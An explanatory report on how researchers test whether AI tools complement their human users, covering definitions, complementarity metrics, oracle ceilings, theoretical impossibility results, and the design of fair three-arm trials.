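# Testing whether AI tools complement the people who use them

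## What it means for an AI tool to complement its user

An AI tool complements its user when the two together do better work than either would alone, and when the person still supplies some of the judgment and remains able to do so. The question arises wherever people make decisions with a machine's help, such as when a radiologist reads scans with a detection model, a loan officer uses a risk score, or a programmer works with a coding assistant. Such tools often help, but a test that only compares people with and without the tool cannot show whether it meets this narrower standard.

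### Three scores and three questions

Most tests in this field follow the same basic design. Researchers collect a set of items, each a single case, question or task, such as one X-ray to diagnose. For each item, they decide which answer will count as correct (the ground truth). Then they score the person without the AI (human alone), the AI without the person (AI alone), and the person working with the AI (the team).

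Suppose that out of 100 cases, a person alone gets 70 right and an AI alone gets 80. If the person gets 78 right using the AI, this is augmentation, because the team does better than the person alone, even though it does worse than the AI alone. If the team gets 84, it does better than either alone. This is complementarity, which some papers call synergy or complementary team performance.

To score 78, the user might have overruled the AI on twelve cases, correcting a wrong answer on five and replacing a right answer with a wrong one on seven. To score 84, the user might have corrected seven wrong answers and replaced three right ones. A user who accepts every answer without reading it scores 80, ten more than when working unaided, and the whole gain comes from the AI's own answers. This is substitution, even though the usual before-and-after chart would show it as a success.

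So there are three questions here, and people often run them together:

1. Does the team beat the person?
2. Does the team beat the better of the two?
3. Does the person still contribute, and keep the ability to do the work?

Any study with a group that works unaided can answer the first question. The second also requires the AI's own score on the same items. The third concerns both the user's contribution and their ability. An item-by-item record of what the user changed shows their contribution, but measuring their ability requires testing them again without the AI, preferably after months of use.

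Suppose a user who accepts all of the tool's advice scored 70 without it at first, but scores only 62 without it a year later. The claim "Users are ten points more accurate with our assistant" was true on the day of the test. But the user added nothing, so the team never beat the AI alone, and the user is now worse at the job. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2023) treats beating the unaided person as the minimum to expect, and notes that many studies meet that minimum mainly because the AI was more accurate than the people it advised. Always following the advice would have been enough. The paper says that one then has to ask "why a human should be involved at all", ethical and legal considerations aside.

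A hospital may need a doctor to take responsibility for a diagnosis even if the doctor's review doesn't make it more accurate. That can be a good reason to keep the doctor, but it doesn't show that the tool complements the doctor's judgment.

The second and third questions can also have different answers. A team may score 84 this year while the user's unaided skill declines. The seven corrections that lifted the team above the AI depended on that skill, so the gain is at risk even if the tool doesn't change.

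### Where a joint gain can come from

If a person and an AI made the same mistakes, they would do no better together than alone. *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2024) traces the differences between human and AI mistakes to two sources.

One way an AI tool and its user can complement each other is by having different information. A model that diagnoses from X-rays uses only the image, while the radiologist may also have spoken to the patient and read the medical records. Conversely, a driver-assistance system may use lidar to measure distance with laser light, which the driver cannot do unaided.

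The other source of complementarity is capability, because people and models process the same information differently. A model encodes relationships inferred from a great deal of training data, and it can detect variations too small for people to notice. People bring beliefs about how the physical and social world works, and they can often handle a new kind of task after a few tries.

Hemmer and colleagues ran an experiment on each source of complementarity. In the first, people estimated house prices with help from a model trained on tabular data, and they could also see a photograph of the house, which the model could not. In the second, people classified images with one of two models, one of which differed from them in ability more than the other. Both kinds of difference increased how much teams could gain from working together and how much they did gain, and the teams achieved complementarity.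 People's advantage in the first experiment came from a photograph that the researchers withheld from the model, so some of it may disappear with a model that accepts images.

When a user and an AI tool make different mistakes, together they can do better than either alone, but only if the user knows in each case whose answer to take. Hemmer and colleagues note that people generally do better with a good model than without one, but that in the vast majority of studies the team does worse than the AI alone.

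In *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) gather proposed conditions for a human–AI team to achieve its potential gains, drawing on cognitive science, research on teams and several neighbouring fields. One condition is the kind of task. They expect the largest gains in complex, uncertain work where the errors of people and machines offset each other, with medical diagnosis as the standard example. In tightly structured tasks the AI alone often does best, and in open-ended work that depends on unwritten context they think people still have the advantage.

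Complementarity also depends on the users, who need an accurate picture of what the AI can and cannot do, and trust that matches its actual reliability. Trust can drop sharply after one visible error, although such an error sometimes teaches people when to check. Novices may need more guidance and firmer guardrails, whereas an expert may get more from an AI that argues back. Tired users make more mistakes and respond less to the AI's alerts. Clear roles help, and teams in which people are the minority can have lower trust and weaker shared knowledge. Gonzalez and colleagues therefore advise designers to state the goals and limits, divide the roles, show uncertainty so that users question the output, and train people and the system together. They also recommend that evaluators record measures such as workload balance and how often the team recovers from an error, since a team can have a good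 average score and still be fragile.

Gonzalez and colleagues' paper is a synthesis that reports no new experiment, and it is best read as a list of places to look. They acknowledge that much of the evidence comes from laboratory studies, small deployments and early prototypes. They are also somewhat generous to the 2024 meta-analysis they rely on, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that teams performed worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Which tasks suit the AI and which suit the person also changes whenever the models improve.

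### Four ways to share the work

"Working with an AI" covers several arrangements, and a result for one need not carry over to another.

- **Advice before a decision:** the AI offers an answer, perhaps with a confidence score or an explanation, and the person decides.
- **Routing:** a rule sends each item either to the person or to the AI, usually according to how confident the AI is.
- **Conversation:** the person and a chatbot go back and forth, and the person chooses what to ask and what to use.
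- **Delegation to an agent:** the person hands over a whole task to an AI system that plans and carries out the steps, then reviews the result.

The user's contribution depends on how the tool is used. When the tool gives advice, the user decides whether to accept or overrule it. When a system routes each item to either the AI or the person, the person may never see the items the AI handles, so the system can outperform both of them even though the two never decide an item together. In a conversation, much depends on the questions the user asks, and with an agent, on the user's instructions and final check.

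### Reading the numbers

Three statistical terms recur in this research.

In a randomised experiment, chance decides who works with the AI and who works without it. If people chose for themselves, the more motivated or skilled ones might pick the AI, and their motivation or skill could explain a difference in scores. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so researchers can attribute a difference between them to the tool if it is larger than chance would likely produce.

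A confidence interval expresses those limits. Researchers calculate a 95% interval using a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. For the team that got 84 of 100 cases right, the interval runs from roughly 77 to 91 if the cases are a random sample of the work, and the AI's score of 80 lies well inside it. Comparing the team and the AI case by case is a more sensitive test, but it doesn't show a clear advantage either. The team differed from the AI on ten cases, seven for the better and three for the worse, and ten tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about a third of the time. The team's score meets the definition of complementarity for those 100 cases, but it is weak evidence that the team would beat the AI on the next 100.

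Hedges' g puts results from different studies on one scale, even if one study counts correct diagnoses and another grades essays. Researchers divide the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. They then shrink the result slightly, because small samples tend to exaggerate it. If people with the AI average eight points more than people without it, and the standard deviation is 16 points, the ratio is 0.5. With ten people in each group, the correction brings g to about 0.48. A positive g here usually means that the team did better than whatever it was compared with. The reader has to check what that was, because the same team can have a positive g against the human alone and a negative one against the AI alone.

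### From symbiosis to complementary team performance

The hope of a joint gain is much older than today's AI. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, took as a model the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which cannot live without each other. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between. Licklider had recorded his own working hours and found that about 85% of the time he supposedly spent thinking went into getting ready to think, through tasks such as finding information, converting figures and plotting graphs. He admitted that a sample of one person was inadequate.

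In that essay, Licklider promised that the partnership would outperform "man alone", which addresses the first of the three questions. There was little point in asking the second when no computer could do the work unaided. Licklider came close to the third in a warning about "humanly extended machines", automated systems in which people stayed on mainly to do what engineers had failed to automate, and were there "more to help than to be helped". Licklider did not count such systems as symbiosis, and did not expect symbiosis to last forever. Machines might eventually do most thinking better, after an interim of perhaps 15 years, though Licklider allowed that the figure "may be 10 or 500".

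Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where each player could consult a chess program (an engine) during the game. *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) describes the match. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess. With engines on both sides they drew 3–3, which Kasparov explained by saying that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. The match illustrates how assistance can level differences in skill, but it cannot show complementarity because neither assisted player faced an engine alone.

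A 2005 online chess tournament open to any mix of people and computers came closer. Teams of people using engines beat the strongest computers, including the supercomputer Hydra, and the winners were two amateurs running three computers. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process beats a strong player with a machine and a worse process, but one tournament is limited evidence for such a general claim.

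Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) provide better evidence about the human side in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*. They compared the same players across conventional chess, "centaur" chess (a person with an engine) and engine chess, in which engines play by themselves after people have selected and tuned them. The data covered 3,281 competitions, according to the Stockholm School of Economics' *Artificial intelligence both substitutes and complements human capabilities*. Once engines entered, they replaced ordinary playing strength, which was no longer associated with better results. They gave value to skill at working with engines, which was associated with better results and was unrelated or even negatively related to playing strength.

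Later, people could add less to an engine's play. In 2017 an engine won the Ultimate Challenge, another tournament open to people with engines, and the best entry pairing a person with an engine came third. This is again a single event, but it fits the mechanism, since a person can improve fewer moves when the engine makes fewer mistakes. A finding of complementarity therefore holds for certain people using a certain system, and it can stop being true as systems improve.

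The definition now in use has the machine's own score built in. Hemmer and colleagues credit it to work by Bansal and others in 2021. Write $L$ for the average loss, meaning how far the answers fall from the ground truth. A team reaches complementary team performance when

$$L_{\text{team}} < \min(L_{\text{human}}, L_{\text{AI}}).$$

The inequality is strict, so a team that only matches the AI does not qualify. The loss can be the share of wrong diagnoses, the average error in a price forecast or another measure that suits the task. "Intelligence augmentation" is a weaker standard, since it requires only that technology improve human performance. The formula does not account for learning or forgetting, but one definition of "hybrid intelligence" also requires that people and AI keep learning from each other.

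### In what sense this is a question of alignment

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend without harmful side effects. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem et al., 2024) reviews more than 400 papers and criticizes the field for often treating alignment as a fixed, one-way process of fitting AI to human goals. Because people change as they use these systems, the paper proposes a framework with two directions. "Aligning AI to humans" covers the familiar work of training and steering models. "Aligning humans to AI" covers how people adapt, and includes helping them to understand, critique and collaborate with AI.

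The second label is unfortunate because it can suggest that people should defer to the AI. The word "critique" counts against that reading, but adaptation alone is a poor goal, because a user who accepts all 100 answers has also adapted thoroughly to the AI. The second and third questions measure the difference between that user and one who has learned when to object.

So an assistant can answer accurately, follow every instruction and still leave its user with less judgment to exercise than before. Grading only the model's answers would miss this harm, because it appears in the user over time. *Position* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025), the later conference version of the review, lists the design of long-term interaction among the significant gaps in the literature. *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025), which sets out plans for a 2026 workshop, still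 lists as open questions how to "uplift and retain human agency" and how to measure alignment in both directions.

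## Checking whether person and AI can gain from each other

A user can improve on an AI tool mainly by being right on items the tool gets wrong. Researchers can measure how often that happens before they run an assisted trial. They give the same items to people and to the AI, let neither see the other's answers, score both against the same ground truth, and record who was right on each item.

The two overall scores don't determine this count. If the person gets 70 of 100 cases right and the AI gets 80, the person's 70 could all be among the AI's 80, and then the person can't correct any of the AI's mistakes. But the 70 could also include all 20 cases the AI gets wrong, and then a perfect division of the work would get every case right.

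### Complementarity potential and effect

Hemmer and colleagues illustrate the count with 25 items that each have one correct answer. The AI gets 13 wrong, the person gets 15 wrong, and they are both wrong on 5. Those numbers fix the whole table:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 2 | 8 |
| **Person wrong** | 10 | 5 |

The complementarity potential is the distance from the better of the two to a perfect score. With $L$ for the average loss, as before,

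$$CP = \min(L_{\text{human}}, L_{\text{AI}}).$$

In the example, if we count errors instead of averaging them, the potential is the AI's 13 errors. The person alone gets 8 of those 13 items right, so the team could fix them by using the person's answer. These 8 are the inherent potential. The other 5 are the collaborative potential, because neither has the right answer and the team can succeed only by producing a new one together. For example, a radiologist might suspect a malignant tumour while the AI reports no cancer. By combining the patient's history with the regions of the scan that influenced the AI's output, they might arrive at the correct diagnosis of a benign tumour.

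The same split works for estimates such as prices, which can be more or less wrong. Write $l_i$ for the loss on item $i$, and suppose the AI is the more accurate of the two overall. Then

$$CP_{\text{inh}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(0,\; l_{\text{AI},i}-l_{\text{human},i}), \qquad CP_{\text{coll}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min(l_{\text{human},i},\; l_{\text{AI},i}).$$

On each item, the inherent part is the loss that the person's answer would remove, and the collaborative part is the rest, so the two parts add up to the AI's total loss. If the person is more accurate overall, the person and the AI swap places in the first formula.

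The complementarity effect is the part of the potential that a team realises:

$$CE = \min(L_{\text{human}}, L_{\text{AI}}) - L_{\text{team}}.$$

A team that makes 9 errors on the 25 items makes 4 fewer than the AI, so it realises 4 of the 13 possible gains, or 31%. In the worked example, the team fixes 3 of the 8 items that the person could solve and 3 of the 5 that neither could, but it spoils 2 that the AI alone had right. Hemmer and colleagues subtract the spoiled answers from the collaborative effect, so it is 3 − 2 = 1, while the inherent effect is 3. This can mislead, because a collaborative effect near zero may mean that the team solved nothing new, or that it solved many new items and spoiled just as many. It is safer to report the gains and losses separately.

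Total potential compares the team with perfect performance, so it can overstate what the team could realistically gain. The inherent part is more useful for deciding whether to run a trial, because it counts corrections that one member of the team can already make.

### How much two experiments realised

In the house-price experiment, 101 people each estimated the prices of 15 houses, first alone and then after seeing a model's estimate. The model had data on each house's location, size and number of rooms. Some participants, chosen at random, also saw a photograph of each house. The table gives the average errors and the measures calculated from them.

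| | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone, average error | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone, average error | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Team, average error | $160,095 | $148,009 |
| Inherent potential | $42,995 | $61,970 |
| Inherent effect | $14,468 | $27,860 |
| Collaborative effect | −$11,483 | −$12,789 |
| Total effect | $2,985 | $15,071 |

The team's lead over the AI was larger than chance would likely produce only when people had the photograph. The photograph gave them more to contribute, and they also used more of what they had, realising 45% of the inherent potential, compared with 34% without it. Even so, the team's error with the photograph was only about 9% lower than the AI's.

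The collaborative effect is negative because people tended to settle between their own estimate and the AI's, which pulled the answer away from the AI's estimate when it was the better one. Settling in between can also help with numerical estimates, because when one is too high and the other too low, a figure between them may be closer to the true value than either. On three of the 15 houses, the team's estimates were on average more accurate than both the person's and the AI's.

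The image experiment varied the AI instead. The 144 participants sorted 15 distorted pictures into 16 classes, such as airplane or dog. Some worked with an ordinary model and the rest with a complementary model, which the researchers had trained to do well on pictures that people find hard. Each model alone got 4 of the 15 pictures wrong, an error rate of 26.7%, and people alone got about 30% wrong. Teams with the ordinary model got 24.7% wrong, and teams with the complementary model 14.6%. The inherent potential was 6.4 percentage points with the ordinary model, of which people realised 58%, and 24.8 points with the complementary model, of which they realised 89%.

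However, the researchers had chosen the 15 pictures so that the two models would be equally accurate. On the full test set, the complementary model erred on 33.75% of pictures and the ordinary one on 26.66%. The experiment shows that different errors help when accuracy is equal, but not whether a developer should give up about seven percentage points of accuracy to get them.

### Opportunity, risk and the oracle ceiling

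*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ et al., 2026) uses simpler measures for answers that are either right or wrong. The opportunity, $\Omega$, is the share of items on which the human is right and the AI wrong. The risk, $R$, is the share on which the human is wrong and the AI right. The oracle ceiling is the accuracy reached by always picking the correct answer when either the human or the AI has it. It equals the AI's accuracy plus $\Omega$.

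The available gain is the smaller of opportunity and risk. To see why, write $B$ for the share of items on which both are right. The AI scores $B + R$, the human scores $B + \Omega$, and the oracle scores $B + \Omega + R$. If the AI is the better of the two, the oracle beats it by $\Omega$, which is then the smaller number. If the human is better, the oracle beats the human by $R$. So

$$\text{gain} = \min(\Omega, R).$$

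In the 25-item example, the opportunity is 8 items, the risk is 10 and the ceiling is 20 correct answers. The ceiling is 8 above the AI's 12, which matches the inherent potential. A large opportunity is not enough on its own. If people could correct the AI on 30% of items but the AI could correct them on only 2%, they could gain at most two percentage points over working alone.

Shi and colleagues did this count on 3,957 items from eight datasets, most of them similar to the work of checking an AI's behaviour. Raters judged, for example, whether an assistant's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. In total, 416 people on the recruitment platform Prolific gave 35,613 judgements, some of them working with AI help. At least three people answered each item without help, and the most common of these answers was used as the human answer.

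These human committees were right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. With Sonnet, the opportunity was 12.7%, the risk 15.5% and the oracle ceiling 78.0%. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 13.2%, 14.2% and 76.6%.

People were more useful partners for the AI than a second AI would have been. Sonnet's and Gemini's errors had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between the errors of people and a model. On the held-out test items, picking the correct answer whenever either model had it would have given 74.9% accuracy. Doing the same with people and one model would have given 78.1% or 79.1%, depending on the model. Gemini was slightly more accurate than people overall, but people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

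Who could help whom also depended on the kind of task, which an average over all tasks would hide. On one group of household-robot tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only 2 that people accepted. Sonnet did better on the safe tasks in that group, correctly accepting 15 that people refused, while people correctly accepted 1 that Sonnet refused.

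### What can inflate the ceiling

An oracle ceiling can be high even when the human knows nothing. Suppose an AI gets 65% of yes-or-no items right, and its partner answers by flipping a coin. The coin is right on half of the AI's errors, so the opportunity is 17.5% and the ceiling is 82.5%, both higher than Shi and colleagues found with people. But nobody could achieve that gain without knowing which items the AI got wrong. The opportunity is smaller with people than with the coin because people tend to get hard items wrong, and so does the AI.

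In several of the eight datasets, each item had only two possible answers, so some of the measured opportunity is probably luck. One way to check is to have a second group answer the items that the first group got right and the AI got wrong. If the first group was guessing, the second should do no better than chance.

Wrong labels cause a similar problem by putting items in the wrong cell. Shi and colleagues required labels to be at least 90% accurate, so label errors could still be almost as common as the opportunity itself. Some items are also ambiguous. In one, raters had to guess which of two nearly identical replies a user had preferred. The user and all three unassisted raters preferred the reply that ended by asking about a movie, while both models chose the other, so the item counts towards the opportunity. But the researchers had left out the earlier conversation, where the movie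 may have come up, so it is hard to say whether the raters noticed something or merely liked the question.

The 12.7% estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. The researchers kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, and they dropped several because AI was already almost perfect on them. The estimate therefore applies to tasks that leave room for correction, and the figure for everyday use of AI could be much lower.

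Finally, the number of people behind each human answer has to stay the same across conditions. Shi and colleagues at first included older data that gave one unassisted group about seven answers per question, compared with roughly three in the assisted groups. Larger committees vote more accurately, so the unassisted group looked better and the apparent effect of assistance reversed. On another dataset, their software discarded 25.8% of unassisted answers because of how people had typed them, but almost none from one of the assisted groups. They corrected both errors before publishing, and they warn others who run such studies about them.

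### What happened when researchers tried to realise the gain

Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help. In the first, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, in random order and without Sonnet's confidence. The committees' overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items Sonnet got wrong, and rose by 7.3 points on items Sonnet got right. The raters' answers had become more like Sonnet's. By the formula above, the opportunity falls from 12.7% to about 7%, which lowers the ceiling from 78% to about 72%.

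In the second, Gemini divided each item into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, which would look like a success in a test of augmentation, but accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

These comparisons are weaker than a randomised experiment because the researchers ran the conditions as separate studies and could not establish that participants were randomly assigned to them. They also sorted the items by the answers each model gave on its own, which were not always the advice that raters saw. On one set of factual questions, the standalone models could search the web but the assistants could not. Showing candidate answers cut human accuracy on that set by 26.3 points, and bad advice may explain part of the drop.

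Still, raters often failed to use good advice shown on the screen. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another listed candidate was right, only 11% of raters who chose a listed candidate picked the right one in the deception dataset, and 16% did in the dataset of preferred replies. Shi and colleagues think showing raters evidence without the AI's verdict would be a more promising start.

Routing avoids this problem because it can use answers that people gave before seeing any advice. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human–AI pairing. Even when they picked the best-performing rule for each combination after seeing the results, routing averaged 0.3 points below the better single source. There were some small gains, however. Across all test items, routing between Sonnet and unassisted raters gained about 0.9 points out of roughly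 12 available.

The obstacle was that confidence identified errors poorly. When an item that Sonnet got right was compared with one it got wrong, its stated confidence was higher on the right one about 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The figure was 68% for Gemini and 64% for the level of agreement within the human committee.

### A smaller opportunity beside a stronger AI

When an AI gets nearly every question right, a person can add little. In an earlier study by an overlapping group of researchers, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,886 items on expert knowledge, factual questions, long documents and deception, and used GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, as the AI. They left one set of 300 questions out of the routing tests because the AI got 98.3% of the test items in that set right, so even a perfect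 partner could have added only 1.7 points.

On the remaining test items, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the majority vote of the human raters 49.9%. People could have corrected the AI on 8.9% of the items (the opportunity) and would have made its answer worse on about 28% (the risk), roughly three times as many. The risk follows from the opportunity, because risk minus opportunity always equals the AI's lead in accuracy, here 19 points.

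The best routing rules reached 69.3%, 0.4 points above the AI, or about four more items out of 952. Xu and colleagues estimate that a study like theirs would detect an effect that small only about 5% of the time, so the result is compatible with no gain. The rules they tested left 93% to 99% of items to the AI.

They also tried showing people the AI's top two answers, with brief explanations, on items where the AI had little confidence. On the 122 such items in the test set, individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Most of this gain was substitution, since it came from people adopting the AI's correct suggestions. They improved by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, a gain that chance could easily produce.

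Dividing items into subtasks worked on some factual questions and long texts but failed on deception. The AI split up the subject of a conversation, such as gardening advice, and never included a subtask on whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. The majority vote under this method was wrong on all 17 low-confidence deception items in the test set.

Xu and colleagues also looked for patterns in who was right. In one set of factual questions, all 12 questions on which people corrected the AI needed only one look-up, while the AI did better when a question required several linked facts. Shi and colleagues turned the earlier findings into instructions for a language model, which read each new question and decided whether a person or the AI should answer it. Without worked examples in the instructions, its choices scored on average 1.1 points below the AI alone, a difference that could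 be due to chance, and 15 points below the oracle ceiling.

A pattern found in one set of tasks may therefore not hold in another, so the count has to use the tasks people will actually do with the tool. When a new model comes out, researchers can reuse the unaided human answers and collect only the new model's answers.

### Why overlapping errors shrink the gain

If human and AI errors were independent, the opportunity would equal the human's accuracy multiplied by the AI's error rate. For Sonnet and the human committees, that is 62.5% of 34.7%, or 21.7%. The actual figure was 12.7%, nine points lower, because Sonnet and the committees got the same items wrong more often than they would have with independent errors.

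Shi and colleagues measure this overlap as

$$C = \Pr(\text{both wrong}) - \Pr(\text{human wrong})\,\Pr(\text{AI wrong}),$$

and it follows that

$$\Omega = \Pr(\text{human right})\,\Pr(\text{AI wrong}) - C, \qquad R = \Pr(\text{AI right})\,\Pr(\text{human wrong}) - C.$$

If both accuracies stay fixed, each extra point of overlap reduces the opportunity and the risk by one point each, so the available gain also falls by one point. These equations assume only that every answer is either right or wrong.

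| | Human alone | AI alone | Opportunity with independent errors | Actual opportunity | Risk | Oracle ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25-item example, Hemmer and colleagues | 40% | 48% | 20.8% | 32% | 40% | 80% |
| Committees and Sonnet, Shi and colleagues | 62.5% | 65.3% | 21.7% | 12.7% | 15.5% | 78.0% |
| Majority vote and GPT-5-mini, Xu and colleagues | 49.9% | 68.9% | 15.5% | 8.9% | about 28% | about 78% |

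The invented example leaves much more room for person and AI to gain from each other than the data do. Its person and AI make the same mistakes less often than they would by chance, whereas the people and models in the two studies tended to fail on the same cases.

Shi and colleagues cite *Bayesian Modeling of Human–AI Complementarity* by Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), along with Hemmer's work, for the principle that a joint gain depends on the person and the AI making different errors. Steyvers and colleagues developed a framework for combining human and AI decisions that takes the confidence of both into account. Confidence matters because the right-or-wrong table shows how much there is to gain, but not whether to believe the person or the AI on a new item.

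### When a fixed way of combining answers cannot help

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, studied the problem by dividing cases into kinds. According to Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, they assume that each answer is one of two options and that the human and the algorithm each have a known error rate on every kind of case. They also assume that the team's error rate on each kind lies between the human's and the algorithm's.

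Under these assumptions, complementarity is impossible if either the person or the AI is at least as good as the other on every kind of case, since the team can never do better than that one on any of them. It is also impossible if neither one's error rate varies between kinds of case.

Each therefore needs an area of advantage, but that alone isn't enough. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of case. The AI errs on 10% of the first and 30% of the second, and the person does the reverse, so both err on 20% overall. If the team's error rate is halfway between theirs on each kind, it is also 20%, and the team only ties. More generally, if the team's error rate is the same weighted average of the two on every kind of case, its overall rate lies between theirs. To beat 20% here, the team has to rely on the AI more for the first kind than for the second.

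The assumption that the team's error lies between the other two suits a user who picks one of two answers, but not numerical estimates. Combining two estimates can give a better one than either, as it did for some of the house prices. Ferrario also proposes a stricter test of complementarity, in which the team has to beat the oracle ceiling. A user who only chooses between the two answers can never pass that test, so comparing results across papers requires checking which standard each one uses.

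Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, ask whether good confidence estimates could solve the problem. They assume that the person and the AI each give a probability that the answer is "yes", and that both are calibrated. For example, when either of them gives 60%, the answer turns out to be "yes" in 60% of those cases. A fixed rule then turns the two probabilities into an answer, for instance by averaging them or following whichever is further from 50%.

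According to the theorem, any such rule will, in some possible situation, be less accurate than the *worse* of the two, unless it essentially always follows the same one. Their proof includes a recipe for building these situations. The following one has 64 cases:

| Cases | Truth | Person's probability of "yes" | AI's probability of "yes" | More confident source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | yes | 60% | 10% | AI: "no" |
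| 2 | no | 60% | 0% | AI: "no" |
| 27 | no | 0% | 10% | person: "no" |
| 3 | yes | 10% | 60% | person: "no" |
| 2 | no | 0% | 60% | person: "no" |
| 27 | no | 10% | 0% | AI: "no" |

The person and the AI are both calibrated. The person gives 60% in five cases, three of which are "yes", and 10% in thirty cases, three of which are "yes". The same is true of the AI. Working alone, each gets 5 of the 64 cases wrong. Following the more confident source always gives "no", which is wrong in 6 cases, and averaging the probabilities leads to the same 6 errors.

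The missing information is how the outcome depends on the two probabilities together. Here, when one gives 60% and the other gives 10%, the correct answer is always "yes". Someone who had seen the outcomes of earlier cases could learn this and get all 64 right, but it can't be learned from either probability alone.

The theorem allows one guaranteed form of collaboration, in which one party makes the decisions and the other overrules it only when completely certain. Being 95% sure is not enough, because a source that is right 95% of the time overall may be right far less often when the other party disagrees. The overruling party must never be wrong when it is certain, which is a hard standard for a person or an AI to meet.

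The result concerns what a rule can guarantee, not how often averaging or following the more confident source fails. It covers questions with two possible answers, scored as right or wrong. Peng and colleagues note that if the score is the squared error of the probability, simple averaging never does worse than the worse source. They leave open what happens with more than two answers. The theorem's rules also leave out information that a real user can get by looking at the case itself.

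Peng and colleagues conclude that to get a guarantee in other cases, a designer needs either independent errors, which nobody can ensure between a person and an AI, or records of how both did on the same items. Such records alone do not guarantee much of a gain. Shi and colleagues had them and fitted several of their routing rules to them, but the signals available on a new item were too weak to show which answer to trust.

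## Setting up a fair comparison with real users

Comparing which items a person and an AI each get right shows how much they could gain from working together. To measure the actual gain, researchers have to give users the tool. Several choices in setting up such a trial can create a false gain or hide a real one.

### The three arms

A trial should have separate arms for the human alone, the AI alone and the two together, and all three should answer the same items. Suppose a vendor reports 85% accuracy on a public benchmark, and doctors using the tool get 82% on their own hospital's cases. The doctors may have made the AI's answers worse, or the hospital's cases may be harder. To tell which, we need the AI's own score on those cases. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) included only studies that reported all three scores, and notes that studies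 of generative AI tend to leave out the AI-alone arm.

The AI-alone arm should use the same model version, instructions and tools that users get. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so a single run per item gives a noisy score. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) used data in which two models each answered every question 50 times. The team arm has the same problem because each user sees only one of the answers the model might have given, even if researchers fix the model version (*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, 2026).

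Unless the trial pins the model version, the provider may change the model halfway through. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running trials of language models. Of the nine challenges they describe, model changes during a trial are the only one they rate as native to language models. An update may appear as a jump in the team's scores but not in the human-alone group's. But a pinned version may be out of date by the time the results appear. Testing a newer version then requires new users for the team arm, because people may treat it differently.

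People in the human-alone arm should keep the tools they normally use, such as reference books or older software. Otherwise the AI gets credit for work those tools would have done. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) avoids this problem by giving a conventional ordering algorithm's recommendation to the person alone, the language model alone, and the two together. The screens should also match across arms. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations, suggests giving the control group the same layout with the AI features disabled.

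However, the usual tools now often include AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological safety tests of AI models, warns that control participants may encounter AI through a search engine or use a chatbot after hours. This would probably shrink the difference between the arms, and might make the control group's mistakes more like the AI's. Whether to allow it depends on the purpose of the trial. A hospital deciding whether to buy a tool needs to compare it with current practice, including any AI its doctors already use, but a test of complementarity needs people working without AI. A large enough trial can include both kinds of control group.

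### Answering first or seeing the AI at once

In an answer-first design, users commit to an answer, see the AI's answer, and then give a final one. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) used it to study advice from several AIs, and participants also rated their confidence before and after the advice. The design records every change of answer, so researchers can distinguish users who already agreed with the AI from users who followed it.

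Recording people's first answers also shows when they switch to the AI's. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 participants' first answers differed from the AI's in 206 cases. In those cases, each extra point of confidence in the first answer, on a five-point scale, was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer.

But committing to an answer can change what people do next. They may defend their answer, or they may notice an AI error that they would have missed if they hadn't thought about the item first. So a good result may not carry over to a tool that shows its advice immediately. Details of the screen could matter too. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), the final screen had the user's first choice already filled in, which made it easy to keep.

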